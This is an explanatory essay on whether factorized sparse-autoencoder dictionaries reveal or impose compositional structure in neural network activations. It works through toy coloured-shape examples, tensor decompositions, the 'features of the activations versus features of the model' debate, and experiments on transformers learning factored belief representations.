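# Do factorized interpretability dictionaries reveal model structure or impose it?

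## What is a factorized dictionary, and what could it get wrong?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how neural networks work on the inside by recording the numbers a network computes between input and output and trying to work out what they represent. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a set of directions, called a dictionary, and describes each internal state of the network as a sum of a few of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the tool back to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning.

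A factorized dictionary constrains its features to be products, or low-rank combinations, of a smaller set of shared parts. For example, it builds a feature for "red square" from a part for red and a part for square. This constraint makes the features look compositional whether or not the network itself works that way.

### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Reading activations one neuron at a time mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across many neurons, and treat how far an activation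 extends along a direction as the strength of a feature.

A neural network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls superposition. The paper's smallest example stores two features in a single number. If the features are the colours red and blue, the number could be +1 when only red is present, −1 when only blue is present and 0 when neither is. This fails only when both colours occur together, because they cancel. If each colour occurs independently on one input in twenty, both occur on one input in 400, and a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. A purely linear decoder never recovers more than 50%, however rare the colours are. Similarly, three features can be stored as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Any feature that occurs alone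 can be recovered exactly, but all three at equal strength sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no features.

So superposition works when features are sparse, and a method for undoing it has to assume sparsity too. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with two small steps. An encoder computes a list of latents from the activation x:

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents:

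x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

ReLU sets negative values to zero, the matrix W and the vectors b and c are learned, and each atom dᵢ is a vector of length one. Training reduces both the squared error between x and x̂ and the sum of the latents, a penalty that drives most of them to zero. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest latents. An input's L0 is the number of latents active on it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses nearly the same two equations but leaves the choice of nonlinearity open.

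Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries, with 512 to 131,072 latents, on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. The training objective does not take into account what the network goes on to do with x. They point this out and use it to their advantage, because it means a feature's later effects can serve as a separate check on the feature.

### Three dictionaries for coloured shapes

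Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, discusses a family of toy codes for coloured shapes that Thorpe devised for neuroscience in 1989. This section uses a simplified version in which a model sees images that each show a square or a circle in red or blue.

The model could store a coloured shape in a joint representation, with one number for each pair: red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. A red square is then (1, 0, 0, 0). It could instead use a factored representation, with one number each for red, blue, square and circle, so that a red square is (1, 0, 1, 0). With two colours and two shapes, both schemes take four numbers. With ten of each, the joint scheme takes 100 and the factored one takes 20.

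The two formats also differ in what a later layer can compute from them. Suppose a neuron should fire only for red squares and blue circles. It can do this from the joint representation by giving positive weights to the numbers for those two combinations, but no weighted sum with a threshold can do it from the factored representation. The totals for a red square and a blue circle add up to the sum of all four weights, and so do the totals for a red circle and a blue square. Because the two pairs have the same sum, the first two totals cannot both be above a threshold while the other two are both below it.

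An analyst fitting a dictionary makes a parallel choice, which may not match the model's. A flat dictionary has four composed features, one atom for each colour-shape pair. An additive dictionary has two colour atoms and two shape atoms, and represents each pair as the sum of one of each. An ordinary SAE may learn either of these. A product dictionary has two colour parts and two shape parts, and the latent for each pair is the product of its parts. Only the product dictionary is factorized in the strict sense, because its architecture forces every latent to be a product of parts.

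| Dictionary | Code for one red square | Code for a red circle beside a blue square | Pieces for ten colours and ten shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | "red square" | "red circle", "blue square" | 100 atoms |
| Additive | "red", "square" | "red", "blue", "square", "circle" | 20 atoms |
| Product | red part × square part | all four pairs | 20 parts, 100 latents |

The middle column shows a real drawback. An additive code gives the same answer for a red circle beside a blue square as for a red square beside a blue circle, because it doesn't record which colour goes with which shape. A product dictionary with a single set of parts has the same problem. Both colour parts and both shape parts are active, so all four products are nonzero, even though only two of the four pairs are in the image. The flat dictionary distinguishes the two images, but it needs one atom per combination.

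Olah also warns that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property, can mislead the analyst. A probe for "red" succeeds on the joint representation because it can add the numbers for red square and red circle, but Olah does not think that representation has a "red" feature. Even in a model with four numbers, a probe can detect a property that the network does not store as a separate unit.

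### Outer products, CP, Tucker and Kronecker

The product dictionary belongs to an older family of models for data with more than two axes. If we show the four images to a network and record two of its neurons, the results form a 2 × 2 × 2 block with colour, shape and neuron as its axes. Mathematicians call such a block a multiway array, or tensor, and each axis a mode (Rakhshan and Rabusseau, 2026, *Tensor Cookbook*).

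The outer product is the basic operation. Give red and blue the loadings (1, 2), and square and circle the loadings (3, 1). Multiplying every colour loading by every shape loading produces a small table:

| | square | circle |
|---|---|---|
| red | 3 | 1 |
| blue | 6 | 2 |

Each row of the table is a multiple of the other. If the two neurons have loadings (1, 2), neuron 1 has the original table and neuron 2 has every entry doubled, so the entry for a blue square on neuron 2 is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. The two tables together form a rank-one component, with one loading vector per mode.

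The **CP decomposition**, also known as PARAFAC, writes an array as a sum of R such components. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) writes the entry at position i, j, k as the sum over r of A(i,r) · B(j,r) · C(k,r). Adding a second component to the one above, with loadings (0, 1) for colour, (0, 1) for shape and (5, 0) for neuron, contributes 5 to the blue circle on neuron 1 and nothing elsewhere. Neuron 1 now has the rows (3, 1) and (6, 7), which are no longer multiples of each other, so producing the block takes two components instead of one. The saving grows with the size of the array. An array of 100 × 100 × 100 has a million entries, while a CP model with five components has 5 × (100 + 100 + 100) = 1,500 numbers.

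The Tucker decomposition combines the loading vectors of different modes in every possible way, and a small core array holds a weight for each combination. In CP, each loading vector is combined with only one fixed vector from each other mode, so CP is the special case in which the core is zero off its diagonal. For a two-way example, suppose the colour loadings are u = (1, 2) and u′ = (0, 1), and the shape loadings are v = (3, 1) and v′ = (0, 1). If the weights are 1 for u with v, 4 for u with v′, 1 for u′ with v and 0 for u′ with v′, the weighted outer products add up to a table with rows (3, 5) and (9, 11).

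Because of this extra freedom, the data cannot determine whether blue loads twice or three times as strongly as red. If we replace u by (1, 3) and change the core weights to 1, 4, 0 and −4, in the same order, the table is still exactly (3, 5) and (9, 11). *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that any invertible mixing of the loadings can be undone in the core, and concludes that individual Tucker loadings and core values are not directly interpretable. CP with three or more modes, by contrast, is usually unique under fairly mild conditions.

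The **Kronecker product** replaces every entry of one array with a copy of another, scaled by that entry. For the loadings above, (1, 2) ⊗ (3, 1) = (3, 1, 6, 2), which is the outer-product table written out in a row. To recover the parts from a long list, the analyst has to decide where to cut it. The list (1, 2, 3, 2, 4, 6) is a single product, (1, 2) ⊗ (1, 2, 3), if it is cut into two blocks of three. If it is cut into three blocks of two, it becomes (1, 2), (3, 2), (4, 6), and no single product gives those blocks. Tarasov and colleagues note that, for matrices in general, the decomposition depends on the chosen block shapes as well as on the matrix.

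### Where the idea comes from, and why anyone factorizes

In the late 1980s, Smolensky proposed that networks might represent structure using products. *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* describes how a network of simple units could hold a structured object such as a string or a sentence. The method splits the object into roles and fillers, such as a position in a string and the letter in that position. It gives each role and each filler its own vector, binds each filler to its role with an outer product, and adds up the bindings. The longer treatment, Smolensky (1990), *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, extends this to trees and to products of three or more vectors.

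Adding outer products keeps each colour matched to its shape in the scene with two objects. In this example, shapes are roles and colours are fillers, with red = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1), square = (1, 1) and circle = (1, −1). A red square beside a blue circle is the sum of two outer products, a table with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying the table by the square vector and dividing by two gives the square's colour, (1, 0), which is red. The same steps with the circle vector give (0, 1), which is blue. Recovery is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent and each role has one filler. A product dictionary with one colour vector and one shape vector per input cannot represent this scene, because it has only one outer product and the scene is a sum of two.

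Smolensky cautions in the earlier paper that the analyst builds complex representations from simpler ones, and that the network does not necessarily do so. The same caution applies to anyone who fits products to activations today.

Two recent papers cite Smolensky as a precedent for their designs. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces KronSAE, which makes every latent a pairwise combination of two parts. PolySAE (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) leaves the latents unchanged and adds optional product terms to the decoder.

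One reason to factorize a dictionary is that the encoder needs fewer projections. In one KronSAE configuration, 8,192 encoder projections produce 16,384 latents, whereas a flat encoder would need one projection per latent. Because latents share projections, the encoder can reuse what it learns about "red" from squares when it encodes circles. A flat dictionary has to learn the colour again for every shape.

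The more ambitious hope is that a factorized dictionary can represent compound concepts. Koromilas and colleagues use the example of "Starbucks". An additive dictionary can give the company its own atom, which hides any connection to "star" and "coffee", or it can add a "star" feature to a "coffee" feature, which doesn't distinguish the company from a text that mentions both a star and coffee. A product term is active only when both parts are, and it can have its own direction.

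These are good reasons to try the method, but the first two would hold even if the network had no compositional structure. Kurochkin and colleagues are right to say that their design "imposes a compositional co-activation prior".

### Present, unique, used

Suppose an analyst fits a product dictionary to a real model and finds a latent for red squares, divided into a red part and a square part. To conclude that the model composes red with square, the analyst needs separate evidence for three claims: that this structure is present in the activations, that no other factorization fits, and that the model's later computation uses the structure. Each claim can be true even if the next is false.

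Whether factored structure is present in a model's activations depends on their geometry and statistics, and in the toy model we can check for it by subtraction. In the factored representation, a red square minus a blue square is (1, −1, 0, 0), and a red circle minus a blue circle is the same vector, so changing the colour has the same effect whatever the shape. In the joint representation, the two differences are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which have no nonzero entries in common. This comparison is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because a flexible enough dictionary can reconstruct both kinds of activation.

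Uniqueness is harder to establish than presence, and it can fail even when presence is beyond doubt. In the factored representation, the natural additive dictionary has the atoms red, blue, square and circle. If we add the square direction to both colour atoms and subtract it from both shape atoms, every sum of a colour and a shape stays the same, but the atoms become (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), zero, and (0, 0, −1, 1). An analyst would delete the zero and label the others "red square", "blue square" and "change the square to a circle". This dictionary reconstructs all four activations perfectly, with three atoms instead of four and an average L0 of 1.5 instead of 2. Scaling the atoms to length one doesn't change these results. The new dictionary therefore looks better on the usual criteria, but it gives a different account of the model. Evidence for uniqueness has to come from a theorem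 whose conditions the data satisfy or from refitting under different assumptions, not from the quality of the fit.

Common quality scores also provide little evidence that an SAE's directions are the right ones. Shi and colleagues report a finding by Korznikov and co-workers that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

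Saying that a model uses a feature is a claim about cause and effect. The toy model may encode shape in its activations while every later layer depends only on colour. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes "features of the activations", which help explain the statistical structure of activation space, from "features of the model", which the model's own computations use. It argues that methods which decompose activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations. In the comments, a reader objects that one could notice a space splitting into a colour part and a shape part without looking at later layers. The respondent agrees but asks how anyone would know that this split, rather than a set of composed features, matches the model. The respondent also concedes that the argument is not conclusive.

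Bricken and colleagues had a related worry in 2023, that a sufficiently powerful dictionary-learning method might recover features from the activations that the network cannot access. They chose the SAE partly because its encoder resembles a network layer and should be about as powerful. They stayed agnostic about whether models are in some sense composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact. However, they took the recurrence of similar features across models as a sign that features have some existence beyond any one model.

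Shi and colleagues make finer distinctions, with six levels of claim. Presence covers the claims that a feature is statistically encoded in an activation and that a stated kind of decoder can recover it. Uniqueness corresponds to identification, which means recovering the directions themselves. Use covers causal deployment, where changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route, and a demanding final level, where the account predicts outcomes it was never fitted to.

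The remaining level is functional substitution, in which the researcher replaces the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction and checks that the model behaves as before. Passing this test is easy to over-interpret. In the toy model, the flat dictionary, the natural additive one and the odd three-atom one must all pass because their reconstructions are identical. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change one piece at a time, for instance by swapping the red direction for the blue one and checking whether the model then treats a red square as a blue square and a red circle as a blue circle.

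## Can activations alone show whether a model uses parts or combinations?

Two networks can compute the same activations at one layer and use them differently afterwards. Suppose both store coloured shapes in the factored representation. In the first network, one later neuron reads the number for red and another reads the number for square. In the second, one later neuron adds these two numbers and fires only when the total is above 1.5, so it responds only to red squares. The first network uses parts and the second uses a combination, but a method that takes only the activations as input cannot tell them apart, so it will describe at least one of them wrongly. The joint representation has the same problem, because a later neuron can pick out red from it just as a linear probe can.

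Training adjusts each layer of a network to suit the later layers that use its output. The geometry of a layer's activations is thus some evidence of how later layers use them, though how much evidence is disputed.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

The Apollo Research post of January 2025 argues that activations alone are too little to rely on. It distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model and suggests a different standard for each. Features of the activations are good if they describe the activations in as few bits as possible. To judge features of the model, one draws the whole network as a graph, with features as nodes and an edge wherever one feature helps to compute another. The best features give the simplest graph, with few edges and clearly separate modules. The two standards may pick out different features.

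In one of the post's examples, a model computes a function of two inputs, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, but every pair (x, y) in the data lies on a complicated curve. The curve also appears in the activations, so an analyst could easily mistake it for something the model has learned.

In another example, ten ReLU neurons approximate x² for a single input x, and the next layer receives just one weighted sum of the ten. The other nine directions, at right angles to it, are by-products of the computation and have no effect on the output. The post predicts that an SAE, or a principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variance), will return a set of directions, probably none of which is x². In a network this small, the analyst could find the x² direction by looking at the output weights. That is much harder in a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such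 functions with ten neurons each, because the functions have to share neurons. A reader of the post found that analysing the gradients of the output with respect to the activations recovers the x² direction in the small case. But those gradients contain the output weights, so this method uses information from beyond the layer.

The example closest to factorized dictionaries has four objects, red and blue squares and circles, in a model whose later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn the four combinations, because it then needs only one active latent per input, whereas representing colour and shape separately would take two. A researcher could design the dictionary to represent each object as a colour and a shape, but the post calls this "cheating". The researcher would have to know beforehand that the model uses colour and shape separately, and to look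 for a two-by-two structure among an unknown number of other features.

The subtraction test can detect a direct sum without examining later layers. To readers who raise this point, the authors reply that the model need not use that structure. For example, the second network at the start of this section passes the subtraction test but uses the combination "red square".

### The count for nine colours and nine shapes

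Another reader objected that SAEs do not find only combinations. The authors agreed and gave a counterexample. In it, two factors have nine elements each, say nine colours and nine shapes, and an average of three elements per factor are active at a time. A dictionary of all 81 combinations has an L0 of 9, because each active colour pairs with each active shape, while a dictionary of the 18 parts has an L0 of 6. They conclude that a well-tuned SAE will learn the parts.

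With m elements active per factor, the count is m² for combinations and 2m for parts. The counts are equal when m is 2, and combinations have the lower count when m is below 2. Neither formula accounts for how later layers read the activations. The paper adds that the model might be using the 81 combinations even where the parts are sparser, for example because combinations are more convenient for the next computation.

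The preference also depends on how the SAE measures sparsity. Many SAEs penalise the sum of the latents instead of counting them. Suppose the model stores the 18 parts as perpendicular directions of length one, and m colours and m shapes are active with strength 1. The latents of the parts dictionary then add up to 2m. Each atom in the combinations dictionary is a colour plus a shape, divided by √2 to give it length one. Setting the latents for all m² active combinations to √2/m rebuilds the activation exactly, and these latents add up to √2 × m, so the penalty is lower for combinations than for parts. An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute these latents as long as m is fixed.

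| Active per factor | L0 with 81 combinations | L0 with 18 parts | Sum of latents, combinations | Sum of latents, parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 4.24 | 6 |

With three elements active, an SAE that limits L0 should favour parts and one that penalises the sum should favour combinations, even on the same activations. Dictionary size also matters, since an SAE with only 18 latents cannot give each of 81 combinations its own latent. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an SAE whose L0 is too low or too high mixes correlated features, and that most SAEs in use have too low an L0.

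### A toy model with known features

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that the penalty on the sum of latents could lead SAEs to learn common combinations instead of the individual features. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this on a network whose features they had chosen.

The network compresses four numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct the original four. The four numbers represent two colours, red and blue, and two shapes, square and circle. Every input has one colour and one shape, and all four combinations are equally likely. After training, the network represented red and blue at opposite ends of one axis of its two-dimensional hidden layer, and square and circle at opposite ends of the other. An SAE that recovered these true features would have four atoms pointing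 along the axes, one for each feature.

In the first runs, colour and shape always had the same strength. Five SAEs trained with the same settings all mostly learned directions that lie between the axes and stand for pairs such as "red square". Only one of the five found a single true feature. Changing the learning rate and the size of the penalty did not reliably help. The researchers were surprised that the SAEs found the pairs even more cleanly when colour and shape varied in strength independently.

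They also tried Till's suggested remedy, an extra penalty on atoms that point in similar directions. One version made no difference, because four diagonal atoms are as spread out as four atoms on the axes. In another version, some atoms collapsed onto each other. Finally, they presented a colour or a shape by itself in 75% of the inputs. More SAEs then found the true features, but still no learning rate or penalty made them do so consistently.

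Readers pointed out that the data had favoured the diagonals from the start. If colour and shape both have strength A, every activation lies on a diagonal of the plane. Rebuilding it from the axes takes two latents that add up to 2A, while a diagonal atom needs one latent of √2 × A. The lead author accepted the criticism and wrote that the actual features of the first dataset were not the intended ones. (The exchange describes the diagonals as the principal components of the data. Strictly speaking the variance is equal in every direction, but the argument about cost does not depend on this.)

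The same arithmetic explains the surprising result with independent strengths. If both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the latents of axis atoms add up to 1 on average and those of diagonal atoms to about 0.94, so the diagonals still have a slightly lower total. But this does not explain the last experiment, where 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. There the averages are about 0.63 for the axes and 0.77 for the diagonals, so the true features have the lower total, and SAEs that missed them had failed to minimise their own training objective. Till had noticed something similar in the comments on the first runs, where few SAEs reached the exact diagonals even though these were optimal.

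Another reader thought the SAEs had succeeded, because they had found four directions from which every input can be rebuilt, and the activations don't show which axes the researchers consider the true ones. Anders replied that this could still cause problems in a language model. If a dictionary has separate features for "the" in context A, context B and context C, it is not obvious how to recover a feature for "the" from them.

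The experiment is also very small, with only as many pairs as parts. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the parts when the sets are large and each pair is rare. A commenter also recalled that SAEs had done well in an earlier experiment with many more features. So the result shows that an SAE can learn combinations when the researcher knows the parts, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

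Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare a dictionary against, so Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for signs of combination in the dictionaries themselves. They trained a second SAE on the atoms of an SAE with 49,152 latents, which had been trained on the small language model GPT-2. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each atom. An atom for Albert Einstein, for instance, was split into pieces for science, famous people, Germany and a few other things, including words that start with a capital E. When given descriptions of such pieces, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, picked the right atom out of five in 73% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

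The pieces also resembled the latents of smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2, which fits the idea that a bigger dictionary uses its extra room for combinations. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms, and it is itself an SAE trained to favor sparse descriptions. It doesn't show whether GPT-2 processes "Einstein" as a unit or as a list of attributes. *Tree SAE* (2026) still lists composed features, such as "red triangle", among the known problems of SAE training.

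### What each encoder can pick out

An SAE builds in assumptions through its encoder as well as its sparsity penalty. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the encoder's assumptions concern how concepts are arranged in activation space. The encoder computes a weighted sum for each latent, then replaces the resulting list with the nearest permitted list. With ReLU, the permitted lists have no negative entries. With TopK, which keeps only the K largest latents, they also have at most K positive entries.

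This step determines the shape of the region in which a latent can be active. A ReLU latent is active on a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of latents in JumpReLU, a variant that also removes small positive values. Such a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. If three concepts form clusters at 1, 2 and 3 along a line, no single boundary isolates the middle one. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, those with the largest values, so their regions are wedges that spread out from a point. Hindupur and colleagues describe a duality between encoders and arrangements of concepts, in which each implies a suitable form of the other.

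In their main experiment, they generated clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. A straight line could separate the clusters far from the origin, but not the ones close to it. They trained several kinds of SAE and scored each latent by F1, which is 1 only if the latent is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a separable cluster but never above 0.5 on one that was not separable. TopK had some difficulty with both. They then designed SpaDE, an SAE that measures the distance from the activation to a set of learned points, and its best latents scored 1 on both clusters.

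A second experiment used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small K could suit all five. The other encoders adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster, with varying success. SpaDE also had the most selective latents on activations from a vision model, DINOv2. But SpaDE is not neutral, since it assumes that distance separates concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues do not present it as the best SAE for every purpose. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, a summary of the work, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) warn that the usual plots of reconstruction error against sparsity are not enough to compare how well SAEs extract concepts.

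The concepts in these tests are mutually exclusive, so the tests do not cover pairs such as colour and shape that occur together, but the same geometry applies. With colour on one axis of a plane and shape on the other, "red" is a half-plane, and "red square" is a corner that one straight line can separate from the rest. A ReLU encoder can represent either with a single latent, so the sparsity penalty and the dictionary size determine whether it uses parts or combinations. It cannot represent "red square or blue circle" with a single latent, because those are opposite corners, even if a later part of the network depends on that category.

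A follow-up, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), traces the assumptions to the definition of a concept. Standard SAEs treat a concept as a direction, so the rebuilt activations can extend outwards without limit. Other methods treat concepts as points and rebuild activations as weighted averages of them, so the rebuilt activations always stay between those points. A product constraint is another such assumption.

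### Is one layer a good place to start?

Several readers of the Apollo Research post thought its title claimed too much. One argued that a layer's activations are a very good starting point, even if they are not sufficient, because they form a relatively simple space that contains everything the model needs for its prediction. Another described single-layer work as a bet that its features are a big step in the right direction, which researchers can merge or adjust later when they connect the layers. A third called the choice between "red square" and "red" plus "square" moot.

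The authors answered that most of these defences would apply equally well to individual neurons. Neuron values represent the activation with no reconstruction error, and every feature of the model is a weighted combination of neurons. Researchers gave up on reading neurons one by one because finding the right combinations is the whole task. If researchers need information from later layers to find those combinations, the authors say, they have conceded the argument.

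This reply is a good argument against the claim that any faithful description will do, but it does not refute the bet. An SAE feature for "red square" is much easier to understand than a few hundred neuron values, and a researcher who finds one can then test whether the model uses it. The reply does mean that the investigation can't end with the dictionary.

Using activations from more layers is not enough by itself. Crosscoders, for example, are dictionaries that reconstruct the activations of several layers at once. A reader noted that if a layer merely rotates its input, a curve in the data that the model doesn't use will keep its shape, and a crosscoder will split it into features just as an SAE would. The reader added that nothing makes a crosscoder favor parts over combinations if both are available at every layer. The authors agreed with both points.

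Lucius Bushnaq, who co-wrote the post, has also questioned whether "parts or combinations" needs a single answer. He imagines a model with a thousand animal features in a space of fifty dimensions, each an attribute such as size or furriness. One circuit reads the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Another reads furriness to work out whether people with allergies might have a problem. The activation can be written as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes, but adding the two sums gives twice the activation. No dictionary can therefore include all 1,050 features and give each one the value that its circuit reads. Some readers replied that an elephant made entirely of attributes is not a separate concept, so the attributes are the real units. Bushnaq answered that a graph drawn only with attributes would give the elephant circuit fifty small connections, and nobody looking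 at it would recognise what the circuit does.

The research that followed from the post decomposes weights instead of activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into sums of rank-one matrices. These pieces are trained so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. The model's output should hold up when any combination of the others is removed, including combinations that an adversarial procedure picks to do the most damage. The pieces were about as interpretable as the features of transcoders, which are dictionaries that imitate a layer's computation, and were less prone to splitting one feature into several.

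The two example networks with identical activations differ only in their later weights, so a method of this kind at least has the relevant information. It still involves choices by the researchers, who use rank-one pieces because whole-network components would take too much memory. They concede in a footnote that one must first accept that networks outside toy examples have "ground truth" mechanisms to find.

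## Do neural networks represent the world in factors at all?

A factorized dictionary can reveal factors only if the network has some. Nobody knows the true parts of ordinary text, so the best evidence comes from training small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on artificial data whose parts the researchers designed. These models form factored representations, but the factors combine by addition rather than multiplication.

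### Five processes behind one stream of tokens

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on data generated by five random processes running side by side. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, and each combination has its own token. The transformer receives only the token numbers, so its input doesn't show that each token represents five symbols.

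Each process has a hidden state that influences its future symbols. To predict well, the network has to track a belief about each process's state, based on the tokens so far. For a process with three hidden states, this belief is three probabilities that sum to one, so two numbers are enough to specify it. (Two of the processes have no finite set of hidden states, but two numbers are enough for each of them as well.) A factored representation of all five beliefs therefore needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while a joint representation, with a probability for every combination of states, needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

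Suppose, in a smaller case, that two processes have two states each, and the probability of the first state is 0.8 for one process and 0.3 for the other. The factored representation is (0.8, 0.3). If the processes are independent given the tokens, the joint representation is (0.24, 0.56, 0.06, 0.14), and the factored one loses nothing, because multiplying the two probabilities and their complements gives the joint entries. Adding the first two joint entries gives back 0.8, and adding the first and third gives back 0.3.

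Because these sums are linear, a linear probe can read each process's belief from either format. Shai and colleagues recovered all five beliefs by linear regression, but that result could not distinguish the formats, so they counted dimensions. Covering 95% of the variance of the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. At that threshold, a factored representation is predicted to need 10 dimensions and a joint one 135.

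The main model's activations had only 120 dimensions, too few for the 242-dimensional joint representation, so this result alone would prove little. But a model with 480-dimensional activations, which had enough room, also settled close to the factored prediction. Longer sequences made no meaningful difference.

### A separate plane for each process

Shai and colleagues used a "vary-one analysis" to find out how the network divides its total of about ten dimensions among the five processes, which the total alone does not show. They held the symbols of four processes fixed, let the fifth vary, and subtracted the average activation, which removes the contribution of the fixed four. They repeated this for many settings of the fixed four, pooled the results, and ran a principal component analysis.

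This extends the subtraction test for coloured shapes. If the network uses a joint representation of colour and shape, varying the colour moves the activation along a different line for each shape, so describing the pooled results takes two dimensions instead of one.

In the trained transformer, the dimension counts for the five processes added up to 14. The combined data from varying one process at a time took up 12 dimensions, so the processes shared few directions. The paper takes this near-match as evidence that their subspaces are at right angles, but it shows only that the subspaces are nearly linearly independent, since two lines ten degrees apart also span two dimensions.

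A second measure tests the angles directly. For two subspaces A and B, it averages the squared cosines of the k principal angles between them, where k is the dimension of the smaller subspace:

overlap(A, B) = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

The overlap is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 if the larger contains the smaller. Two lines 60 degrees apart have an overlap of 0.25. During training, the overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only in each process's first two principal components. Each belief requires two dimensions.

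The division begins before the first layer, where a transformer looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. After training, the embeddings had about 12 important dimensions. Each token combines five hidden symbols, three with three possible values and two with four. Coding the symbols separately takes two dimensions for each three-way choice and three for each four-way choice, which gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. The network had thus split each token into its five hidden symbols. Shai and colleagues take this as a hint that later layers use the subspaces, but they did not test it by changing activations.

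### Factoring when it costs accuracy

The processes do not have to be independent for factoring to work. In another experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged them in a chain, so that the symbols of earlier processes changed the behaviour of later ones. The activations again settled at about ten dimensions. Because the tokens show every symbol, the network can account for this influence and still update each belief separately.

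With noise, a factored representation makes worse predictions than a joint one. Shai and colleagues added noise by replacing each token with a random one with probability ε. A surprising token may then be genuine and informative about all five processes, or it may be noise and informative about none. This makes the correct beliefs about the processes correlated, and five separate lists of beliefs cannot represent that correlation.

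At every noise level, the activations shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With ε at 0.05 or below, they stayed close to ten. At higher levels they gradually spread into more dimensions, although even at ε = 0.5 the final pattern was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

The paper concludes that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring. But gradient descent may have learned the separate beliefs before the correlations simply because they account for most of the possible improvement in prediction, without favouring factors as such. The wide model trained without noise is better evidence of a bias, because it had room for either format and could predict perfectly with either, yet it ended up with the smaller one.

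Recurrent networks, an older design that updates a stored state one token at a time, gave partly similar results. A simple recurrent network with a state of 32 numbers matched the transformer, with ten components covering about 95% of the variance. With 64 numbers, it needed about 16 components. In an LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent design, the variance was spread across more components even with 32 numbers. A recurrent network with 256 numbers had enough room for the joint representation but stayed much closer to the factored one.

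### Agents that respond to each other

In *Beliefs in Feedback* (November 2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues extended this work to processes that influence each other in both directions. These processes, called "agents", are small random machines with a hidden state. Each agent's output is the other's next input, and a transformer learns to predict the stream of paired outputs. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that if an observer's beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent as long as the observer sees both outputs, so the beliefs can still be stored separately without loss.

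To see how the saving grows with the number of agents, they connected several in a chain, with each passing its output to the next. With N agents, the factored form needs 8N dimensions and the joint form needs 9ᴺ − 1. For five agents, that is 40 dimensions versus 59,048. With three, four and five agents, the number of components covering 95% of the variance was within one of the factored prediction, whereas the joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 components.

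Probes recovered the beliefs about both agents almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. In one version of the experiment, probes on the untrained network already explained at least 83% of the variance. The more informative test was an intervention:

1. The researchers modelled the last layer's activation as a constant plus a linear contribution from the belief about each agent.
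2. They took the belief about one agent from a different sequence and added the difference between its contribution and the original one to the activation.
3. They compared the network's new prediction with the one that Bayes' rule gives for the altered pair of beliefs.

The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited prediction and the target. Mixing the old and new beliefs in various proportions produced the corresponding intermediate predictions. The first step mattered a lot, because reversing the probes alone did not produce effective edits. The probes sometimes picked up faint directions that reflect a belief but have little effect on the output.

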